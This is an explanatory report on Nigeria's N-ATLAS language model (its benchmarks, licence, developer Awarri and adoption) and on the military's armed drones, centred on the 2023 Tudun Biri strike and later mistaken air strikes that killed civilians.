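The AfroBench-LITE test compared N-ATLAS only with small Llama models. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) compared N-ATLAS with much larger models on 100 questions about Nigerian population and health statistics. Native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University wrote the questions in the Nigerian languages. N-ATLAS answered 15% correctly in English, 12% in Hausa, 11% in Pidgin, 8% in Yoruba and 6% in Igbo. Across the four Nigerian languages it averaged 9.2%, against 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, 24% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 23% for xAI's Grok 4.6.

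N-ATLAS did well for its size, matching the 235-billion-parameter Chinese model Qwen3 and beating the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3, which averaged 6.2%. The ranking of its own languages is less meaningful because each question is worth one point, so only two answers separate Igbo from Yoruba, and 81 of the Nigerian answers come from a single survey report.

None of the models got more than 31% of these questions right in any language. The three strongest scored between 66% and 79% in English on matching questions about Britain and the United States. Asking the eight models to reply in English to questions in Nigerian languages hardly helped, so they mostly lacked the facts in any language. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a small model on Nigerian languages doesn't supply Nigerian knowledge. A developer could work around this by giving N-ATLAS the relevant document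 along with the question, though its reading comprehension scores of 36 to 44 in the three languages suggest the model would often misread the document.

The test did not measure fluency, which Awarri mainly set out to improve. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) came closer but did not include N-ATLAS. Human raters scored answers out of 8. The average for a small Llama 3 model fell from 3.03 to zero when the prompts switched to Igbo, while the average for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 barely changed, from 3.20 to 3.12. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did better in Igbo. A small model needs the sort of training Awarri provided, but developers who can afford a large one may not need N-ATLAS.

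N-ATLAS is small enough that Afolabi and colleagues ran it on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A university or hospital could do the same, and so avoid sending its data abroad or paying a foreign company for each question.

### Is it open source?

The N-ATLAS licence restricts who may use the model and for what purpose. The ministry calls the model open source, but the usual definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains, rules out both kinds of restriction.

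The N-ATLAS licence limits free use to organisations or projects with at most 1,000 active users, counting everyone who interacts with the model's output in a 30-day period. Above that, they need a commercial licence from Awarri, in partnership with the ministry. But the terms also require a separate agreement for any "commercial or large-scale enterprise use", so it is unclear whether a business with 50 customers can use the model for free. Modified versions must carry the same licence, and renamed ones must add "Powered by Awarri".

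The cap is very low. A large secondary school could exceed it, as could almost any of the government services that Awarri lists as uses for the model. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires a special agreement only for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

The licence also bans surveillance, disinformation and "military, intelligence, or weaponized deployment". These limits also put N-ATLAS outside the definition, though many people would welcome them. They restrict the state less than outside users, because the federal government is one of the licensors and could presumably grant its own agencies other terms. "Open-weight" would be more accurate, since anyone who accepts the conditions and shares contact details can download the model's parameters and adapt them.

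Developers have less restrictive alternatives, at least for speech. *NaijaVox-V1*, Axiveri's 2026 speech recognition model for the same four languages and Pidgin, has an Apache 2.0 licence with no user cap, although Axiveri adds its own list of banned uses. Axiveri's founder, Emmanuel Ariyo, trained the model in about 20 hours. The second version, *NaijaVox 2.0*, gets 19.6% of words wrong in Nigerian English, 22.3% in Yoruba, 25.8% in Hausa and 30.5% in Igbo. Awarri has claimed "over 80% accuracy" for its models. If that means the share of words transcribed correctly, it would be better than NaijaVox 2.0 in most of these languages, but there is no shared test to confirm this.

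### The case for the project, and for Awarri

In the ministry's (FMCIDE's) launch statement, *Nigeria Launches Landmark AI Model Powered by Awarri*, Tijani called N-ATLAS "a national commitment to unity, inclusion, and global contribution". The ministry argues that Nigeria's more than 500 languages need a place in AI, and that a shared model will let others build tools for schools, clinics and businesses. Awarri's lead engineer, Sunday Afariogun, makes the practical case better. He told TechCabal that many Nigerians speak a language they cannot write, so a farmer who knows no English and cannot read or write should be able to ask in Hausa about planting maize.

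Awarri also argues, on grounds of sovereignty, that Nigeria should not depend on foreign companies to represent its languages. N-ATLAS reduces that dependence only a little. Its base model comes from Meta, and Google and OpenAI systems translated its training data. Awarri rents computing power from Amazon and Google because Nigeria has few data centres that can train large models. Still, no foreign company can switch off a copy that runs on a Nigerian machine.

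The choice of Awarri surprised some people. Silas Adekunle and Eniola Edun founded the company in 2019, and it had opened its AI research lab only about a year before it took on the national model, according to People of Color in Tech's *Meet The Small Startup Behind Nigeria's Multilingual AI Model* (2024). BusinessDay noted that both founders had been better known in gaming. Adekunle had made MekaMon, a four-legged robot for augmented-reality games, and Edun had started a company to promote gaming in Lagos. TechCabal described the details of the government's funding as "opaque", which makes it hard to judge whether the money was well spent. The vague account of the training data is a stronger objection than Awarri's inexperience, since the model did improve on its starting point. Without more detail about the data, other researchers can't find out why Yoruba scored lowest in Awarri's own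 ratings.

### Nigeria's language researchers

Nigeria had plenty of expertise outside Awarri. Masakhane, a volunteer-driven network of researchers across Africa, has spent years building datasets and tests for African languages. One of its best-known members is David Adelani, a Nigerian computer scientist at McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal, who co-wrote *AfroBench*. HausaNLP focuses on Hausa. Two of its leading researchers, Shamsuddeen Muhammad and Idris Abdulmumin, edited the *Proceedings of the 7th Workshop on African Natural Language Processing (AfricaNLP 2026)* with Adelani and others. Data Science Nigeria is better known for training people.

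These researchers had published *AfroBench* nearly two years before Awarri released its model, but the model card reports only human ratings. Running the standard tests would have taken few resources and exposed the weak spots earlier. Academic groups also work on languages that N-ATLAS leaves out. *Ibom NLP* (2025), for example, produced parallel texts for translating Ibibio, Efik, Anaang and Oro.

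In October 2025 Awarri and the Masakhane African Languages Hub joined the same coalition on African language models, which GSMA (2025), the mobile operators' trade association, announced in Kigali. In July 2026 the governments of Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo backed ATLAS Umoja AI, a project to share datasets and expertise across Africa. Tijani presented it as the continental successor to N-ATLAS, according to GSMA (2026).

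### Who uses it

Afariogun said in TechCabal's *The FG released an AI model for Nigerian languages* that the first release was "literally geared towards developers". One early user was Lena, a Lagos education company. Its co-founder Bilesanmi Faruk connected the Yoruba and Nigerian English speech models to a microphone and planned to put them in an offline app for rural pupils. Faruk hoped to reach "the next 100 million learners" this way. Lena would need the commercial licence to serve that many.

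Wider use seems modest. In August 2026 the text model's Hugging Face page showed 259 downloads in the previous month and 18 small applications that used it. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because one copy can serve many people. Awarri does not appear to have released a successor to version 1.0, but it plans to add more languages, support longer texts and train the model on human feedback. Competitors have started working on problems that N-ATLAS handles badly. In August 2026 the Nigerian company Intron released a speech model for people who switch between English and an African language mid-sentence (Whitehead, 2026, *Intron's Sahara v2.5 Handles Mid-Sentence Language Switching*).

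The government appears to have chosen another model for its most visible chatbot. GovGuide, the public-services assistant, takes questions by voice or text in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, the same languages as N-ATLAS. The Nigerian company Publica AI built it with Meta, FMCIDE and NCAIR. In its announcement, FMCIDE credited Meta's open models, including Llama, and did not mention N-ATLAS. TechCabal's *Nigeria launches Meta-backed AI chatbot for government information access* (2026) also reported that GovGuide uses Llama. N-ATLAS is itself a modified Llama, so GovGuide could still be using it, but FMCIDE is unlikely to have left its own national model out of the announcement.

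GovGuide also brought the government closer to Meta, which the Data Protection Commission had recently fined $32.8 million over alleged breaches of the Data Protection Act, including unauthorised data transfers. According to TechCabal, later reports indicated that the Commission had waived the fine after Meta agreed to cover legal costs and support privacy awareness work.

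## The Tudun Biri strike and the military's use of armed drones

Nigeria's AI strategy contains no plans for the armed forces, and the Data Protection Act exempts them from many of its duties. The military bought its armed drones separately, from China and Turkey, to fight two wars inside the country.

Nigeria's military has fought jihadists in the north-east for 17 years, first Boko Haram and later also its offshoot, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). In the north-west it fights bandits, armed gangs that raid villages and kidnap people for ransom. That conflict began as local violence between farmers and herders. By late 2023 it had killed more than 14,000 people in a decade. Abdulrahman's *Anatomy of a Deadly Mistake* takes this figure from the Centre for Democracy and Development, an Abuja think tank. In Kaduna State alone, bandits killed at least 1,266 people between January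 2022 and March 2023, according to government records.

### Chinese drones, then Turkish ones

The air force started with the Chinese CH-3A in 2014, according to an inventory by Mitzer and Oliemans (2021). It lost some of them in service, and the general in charge of US forces in Africa criticised their quality. In October 2020 the air force's commander said that eight more armed drones would soon arrive and that about 70 people would train in China to operate them (Binnie 2020). The order was apparently for two Wing Loong IIs, four CH-4Bs and two more CH-3As. The Wing Loongs had arrived by 10 November, according to Jennings and Binnie (2020).

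The army chose the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, a propeller-driven drone that can circle for many hours and drop small guided bombs. It first ordered six, but American and Canadian sanctions on a key part delayed the purchase, according to the defence site Military Africa. Between May and September 2022, 35 officers and 11 soldiers trained in Turkey to fly and maintain the aircraft.

In December 2024 the army announced that it had acquired 43 TB2s, mainly for the north-west. That number may be a mistake, because Channels TV's *Army Acquires 43 Drones, Wings 46 Turkey-Trained Personnel* also gives 43 as the number of people who received their wings at the ceremony, then gives 22 for the same group. At the usual price of $5 million to $6 million each, 43 drones would have cost at least $215 million. The army chief announced a further purchase in 2026, of drones that Osemekeh (2026) calls "TP-2",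 probably a misprint for TB2.

Drones suit a military that has to cover long distances and difficult terrain without much money. Murtala Abdullahi, an intelligence consultant in northern Nigeria, told the magazine Coda Story that they stay in the air longer than crewed aircraft and cost a small fraction of what American and Israeli models do. He added that China and Turkey, unlike the United States, do not require buyers to have a credible record.

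### The night of 3 December 2023

Tudun Biri has about 40 houses and lies a few kilometres from Kaduna's international airport, which gunmen had invaded the year before the strike. Bandits had attacked the village six or seven times, according to the commander of its volunteer guard. Muslims and Christians served together in the guard and protected each other's festivals.

That Sunday afternoon, soldiers in the nearby forests exchanged fire with a gang and then lost track of it. They later received word that bandits planned to kidnap people at the village's Maulud, a celebration of the Prophet Muhammad's birthday. The soldiers surrounded the area but could not find the gang, so they called for air support. This account comes from soldiers who spoke anonymously to the Nigerian news site HumAngle for *‘They Followed Wrong Intel’* (2023).

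People had come to Tudun Biri from the surrounding hamlets. The organisers had hired a disc jockey and set up a generator and a floodlight near the mosque. The village had no electricity, so the children crowded around the light.

An army drone was overhead. The army later said its troops were on "aerial patrol" when they saw a group of people and "wrongly analyzed and misinterpreted their pattern of activities" as that of bandits. The drone dropped its first bomb at about 10 p.m. Witnesses in Human Rights Watch's *Nigeria: Erroneous Military Airstrike* (2023) put the time at 9:45 or 9:50 and said the bomb killed about 56 people, most of them women and children.

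Survivors called relatives in nearby villages, who came to identify the dead and help the wounded. Then the drone dropped a second bomb. One man told Abdulrahman that he was putting an injured person on a motorcycle when the bomb exploded in front of him. Villagers told Coda Story that the second bomb fell about 30 minutes after the first, while witnesses told Human Rights Watch that it fell at around 11 p.m. People fled, and many stayed away until the police arrived the next day. Some of the wounded may have died in the meantime for lack of help.

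The army and its soldiers disagree about where the mistake began. The army says a patrol misread a crowd. The soldiers said that ground troops had asked for the drone and that its crew received the wrong map coordinates for the target. Both could be true, since a crew that expects to find bandits is more likely to see them. The soldiers' version is in one way worse for the army because, if troops had heard of a plan to attack the Maulud, part of the army knew that a religious gathering was taking place. In that case, either nobody told the drone's crew or the crew knew and fired anyway.

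Neither version explains the second bomb. If the drone stayed overhead, its crew had at least half an hour to watch people collecting bodies. The light should also have raised doubts. "Terrorists never stay in a place where there is light like that," the guard commander told HumAngle.

### The death toll and who took responsibility

The National Emergency Management Agency gave the lowest official figure, 85 dead, and also counted 66 people in hospital, according to DW's *Nigeria launches probe after army drone kills 85 civilians*. The agency was still searching at the time. Trust Radio's *2 years after airstrike, relatives of Tudun Biri victims speak* gives a later figure of 88 without citing a source.

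Amnesty International's *Military attempting to cover up mass killing of civilians* (2023) gives the highest death toll, at more than 120. Amnesty found that villagers had buried 77 people in one of two mass graves, and that more than 17 people from a nearby village were also buried. If those groups don't overlap, they total at least 94, so 85 is best read as a minimum.

The air force denied involvement on 4 December and pointed out that it was not the only service flying armed drones in the area. The army then accepted responsibility in a meeting with the Kaduna State government. The army chief, Taoreed Lagbaja, visited the village on 5 December and apologised.

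Defence Headquarters, which speaks for all the services, gave a different account, claiming that suspected bandits had embedded themselves among the civilians. Amnesty called the two explanations contradictory and accused the authorities of attempting a cover-up. The military seems to have since dropped the claim. In May 2024 its spokesman, Edward Buba, said the victims "were mistaken for terrorists" and did not suggest that any of them were.

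### Did software play a part?

Nearly all the published accounts describe human mistakes. The exception is HumAngle's yearlong investigation, *The Long Road to Justice for Survivors of AI-Enabled Drone Wars* (2026), which reports that the TB2 relies heavily on automated tracking and computer vision, software that picks out objects in camera images. Sources in the army's operations wing said the automated system could not detect the human details of the gathering, which led the operators to interpret it as a probable hostile target.

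This is weak evidence of an AI failure. The sources are anonymous, and what they describe could be a poor picture taken at night. Tracking software can keep a camera on a moving object without identifying it as a bandit. HumAngle puts more of the blame on the military for gathering faulty intelligence, and at least five officers told its reporters about the wrong grid reference. The operator also made the final decision, since he or she has to press a button to release the bomb.

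OECD's *Nigeria to Acquire 43 Turkish Bayraktar TB2 Armed Drones* (2024) also calls the TB2 "AI-enabled", but the label comes from an AI-generated summary of news about the purchase and is not evidence about what happened at Tudun Biri. The military has not released the drone's records, which would provide such evidence.

The army's statement suggests a signature strike, in which an armed force picks targets by how they behave, without knowing who they are. Elke Schwarz, who studies the ethics of military technology at Queen Mary University of London, warned HumAngle that this approach encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over human knowledge. But such strikes can go wrong with or without AI, and misreading a "pattern of activities" led to the strike at Tudun Biri whether or not software had helped to find the pattern.

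Some officials saw the strike as a reason to use more AI. Later that week Paul Dean, a US arms control official, told journalists in Abuja that AI would help armies make better decisions and meet their obligations under the laws of war, according to David's *Accidental Bombing* (2023). Software that recognised children in a crowd might have made the crew hesitate, but it would not have corrected a wrong grid reference. Bandits would also be hard for it to identify, because they often come from the same communities they attack. *Analysts Weigh Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Purposes* (2025), in US Africa Command's magazine ADF, was more cautious and warned that inaccurate AI targeting data could itself lead to attacks on civilians.

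Dean was also promoting an international initiative on responsible military AI that the United States and its partners had launched the month before. He wanted countries to agree on norms that would make their use of the technology predictable and transparent. David's report mentions no Nigerian commitment to the initiative.

### A court martial without a known verdict

On 5 December 2023 President Bola Tinubu ordered a "thorough and full-fledged investigation", which the military conducted. On 2 May 2024 Buba announced that it was complete and that two army personnel would face a court martial for "acts of omission or commission" (Ogbaje, 2024, *Military court martials 2 personnel over Tudun Biri bombing incident*). SABC News reported in *Nigerian officers face court re drone strike that killed 85 civilians* that the inquiry had found the strike should never have happened. One allAfrica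 report of the briefing gives the number of accused as twelve, but other coverage agrees on two.

Buba's announcement left most of the important questions unanswered. In *Nigerian Military Should Provide Details of Investigation into Deadly Airstrike*, Human Rights Watch asked who had conducted the investigation and how, what they had found and what the army would change. Answers would show whether the two accused had misread an image, passed on bad coordinates or approved the second bomb, and whether their commanders shared the blame.

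The military has not published a verdict. Human Rights Watch wrote in *Nigeria Airstrike Victims Need Justice* (December 2024) that the military had disclosed little about the case. When HumAngle asked the villagers about the trial for its 2026 investigation, they had no information, and the army did not answer HumAngle's questions. It is therefore unclear how far the court martial got or whether it has finished.

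### What the villagers received

The government paved the road to Tudun Biri and put up a clinic, a skills centre and solar streetlights. The army built a seven-classroom primary school. But HumAngle found that the school, in a community with more than 500 pupils, had no government-paid teachers and depended on volunteers.

The village received donations. The senators each gave a month's salary, 109 million naira in all, and Kaduna's governor said the state had handed out more than 275 million naira in donations. One resident told Trust Radio that bereaved people received about 2 million naira and the injured 200,000, but he did not regard this as compensation because it came from donors.

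By August 2026, the families had still not received the payment that villagers say the vice-president and governor promised. Many villagers want diyya, the payment that a person responsible for an accidental death makes to the victim's family under Islamic law. About two years after the strike, a military spokesman, Michael Onoja, said officials were still checking who qualified. A deputy imam had heard that the military had already released the money to the government.

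Compensation is possible, though it can be slow. In 2021, the air force killed eight people and injured 30 in Buhari, a village in Yobe State. Three years later, it paid the injured and the families of the dead, and an air commodore apologised to them in person, according to Maina in *After 3 years, Yobe airstrike victims receive compensation, official apology from NAF*.

### Other mistaken air strikes

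Military aircraft had been hitting civilians by mistake for years before Tudun Biri. The table lists some of the deadliest cases and gives the aircraft type where witnesses or officials identified it.

| Date | Place | Aircraft | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Rann, Borno | | 115 |
| December 2022 | Mutumji, Zamfara | | 64 |
| January 2023 | Doma, Nasarawa | Drone, according to the governor | 39 |
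| December 2023 | Tudun Biri, Kaduna | Army drone | 85 to more than 120 |
| April 2024 | Zamfara | | 33 |
| September 2024 | Kaduna | | 24 |
| January 2025 | Tungar Kara, Zamfara | Jet | At least 16 |
| April 2026 | Jilli, Borno–Yobe border | Jets | 56 to more than 100 |
| May 2026 | Tumfa, Zamfara | Jets | 100, according to Amnesty |

The Doma strike resembles Tudun Biri most closely. The air force said it had seen a "logistics truck" surrounded by suspected terrorists, according to HumAngle's *Nigerian Air Force Admits Responsibility For Nasarawa Airstrike That Killed Dozens*. The men were herders who had come to collect cattle that a neighbouring state's livestock guards had seized, and the truck was for the animals. Human Rights Watch (2023) visited a mass grave there that held 31 bodies. The air force took about six months to admit responsibility.

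The military has made the same kind of mistake with crewed jets. At Tungar Kara, a jet bombed vigilantes on motorcycles after the military mistook them for a criminal gang. A farmer told Human Rights Watch that the jet appeared minutes after the vigilantes had ridden past his farm. The two deadliest strikes of 2026 listed above also involved jets, so replacing drones with crewed aircraft would not solve the problem.

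Counts of the dead vary. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch gave a total of more than 300 since 2017. It had used the same figure in June 2023, before Tudun Biri, so the real number was probably well above 300 by May 2024. By the end of 2023, the Nigerian firm Beacon Consulting had counted more than 400 and the newspaper Punch more than 425, a figure cited in *Nigeria's military mistakes cost the country its civilians* (Onuoha and Ojewale, 2023). SOFX's *Nigerian Air Force Bombs ISWAP Supply Market in Borno* (2026) gives a total of at least 500 by April 2026.

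These totals cover both drones and crewed aircraft. Beacon has also attributed 18 mistaken strikes to drones, according to ADF. Drone Wars UK's *Death on Delivery* (2025) counted at least 943 civilians killed by drones in six African countries, including Nigeria, between November 2021 and November 2024.

### The military's defence of air power

On 11 April 2026 the air force bombed a site in Jilli that survivors described as a busy weekly market. AFP's *Nigeria air strike kills dozens of civilians* (2026) cites a UN security report of 56 deaths and an Amnesty count of more than 100. A later investigation, Trust Radio's *Jilli, after the airstrike*, reported that over 280 people were feared dead.

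The military said it had hit a "logistics hub" for ISWAP. The government had closed the market five years earlier, although residents said nobody enforced the order. An intelligence source told AFP that Boko Haram controlled the market and taxed its traders. Defence minister Christopher Musa warned that the military would treat anyone who traded with the militants as a terrorist.

The militants need markets for food and fuel, and bombing one may disrupt their supplies. But Musa argues as if people who sell grain in territory the state has failed to protect were much like fighters. A pilot cannot tell from the air why a trader deals with the militants. Malik Samuel, a researcher at Good Governance Africa, told AFP that some traders want the high prices ISWAP pays, some depend on the group to survive, and others don't know whom they are dealing with.

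The government changed its position within days and ordered a "full and independent investigation" to review the intelligence, targeting and execution of the strike, according to AFP's *Nigeria orders investigation into air strike on market* (2026). The government still described the market as a longstanding insurgent enclave.

Less than a month later, jets struck another market, at Tumfa. A Red Cross official confirmed that the strike had killed "multiple civilians", according to AP's *Nigerian airstrike killed 100 civilians in a market, Amnesty International claims* (2026). Oelofse reported in *Nigeria airstrike kills 100 at market, Amnesty says* (2026) that the military denied harming any civilians. Onoja said that "civilians are not the target" and that the military was doing everything it could to avoid hitting them.

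Commanders are under pressure to act. The day after the Jilli strike, ISWAP killed ten soldiers, including a colonel, at a garrison near Lake Chad. Washington had also been pressing Nigeria to do more against jihadists. Kabir Adamu of Beacon nevertheless wants a "systemic overhaul" of the air campaign, with better intelligence, less reliance on air power and published investigations. Analysts cited by Newsday (2026) blame poor coordination between aircraft and ground troops, a problem the soldiers also described at Tudun Biri.

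The military has promised changes but has published few details. The air force opened an inquiry into accidental strikes in October 2022 and had released no findings by the time of Tudun Biri. Buba promised "extra precautions" in May 2024 without listing them. In January 2026 the air force ordered an investigation into reports of civilian deaths in Niger State, according to News Agency of Nigeria's *NAF orders investigation over alleged civilian casualties in Niger* (2026). The clearest change is at Tudun Biri, where the army stationed soldiers after the strike. Residents told Trust Radio that the village had not been attacked since.

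The air campaign continues. The military said a strike in Zamfara on 1 December 2026 killed "scores" of armed men, according to The Rio Times' *Military Says Zamfara Strike Killed Scores* (2026). The military gave no exact figure, and nobody has independently confirmed who died.
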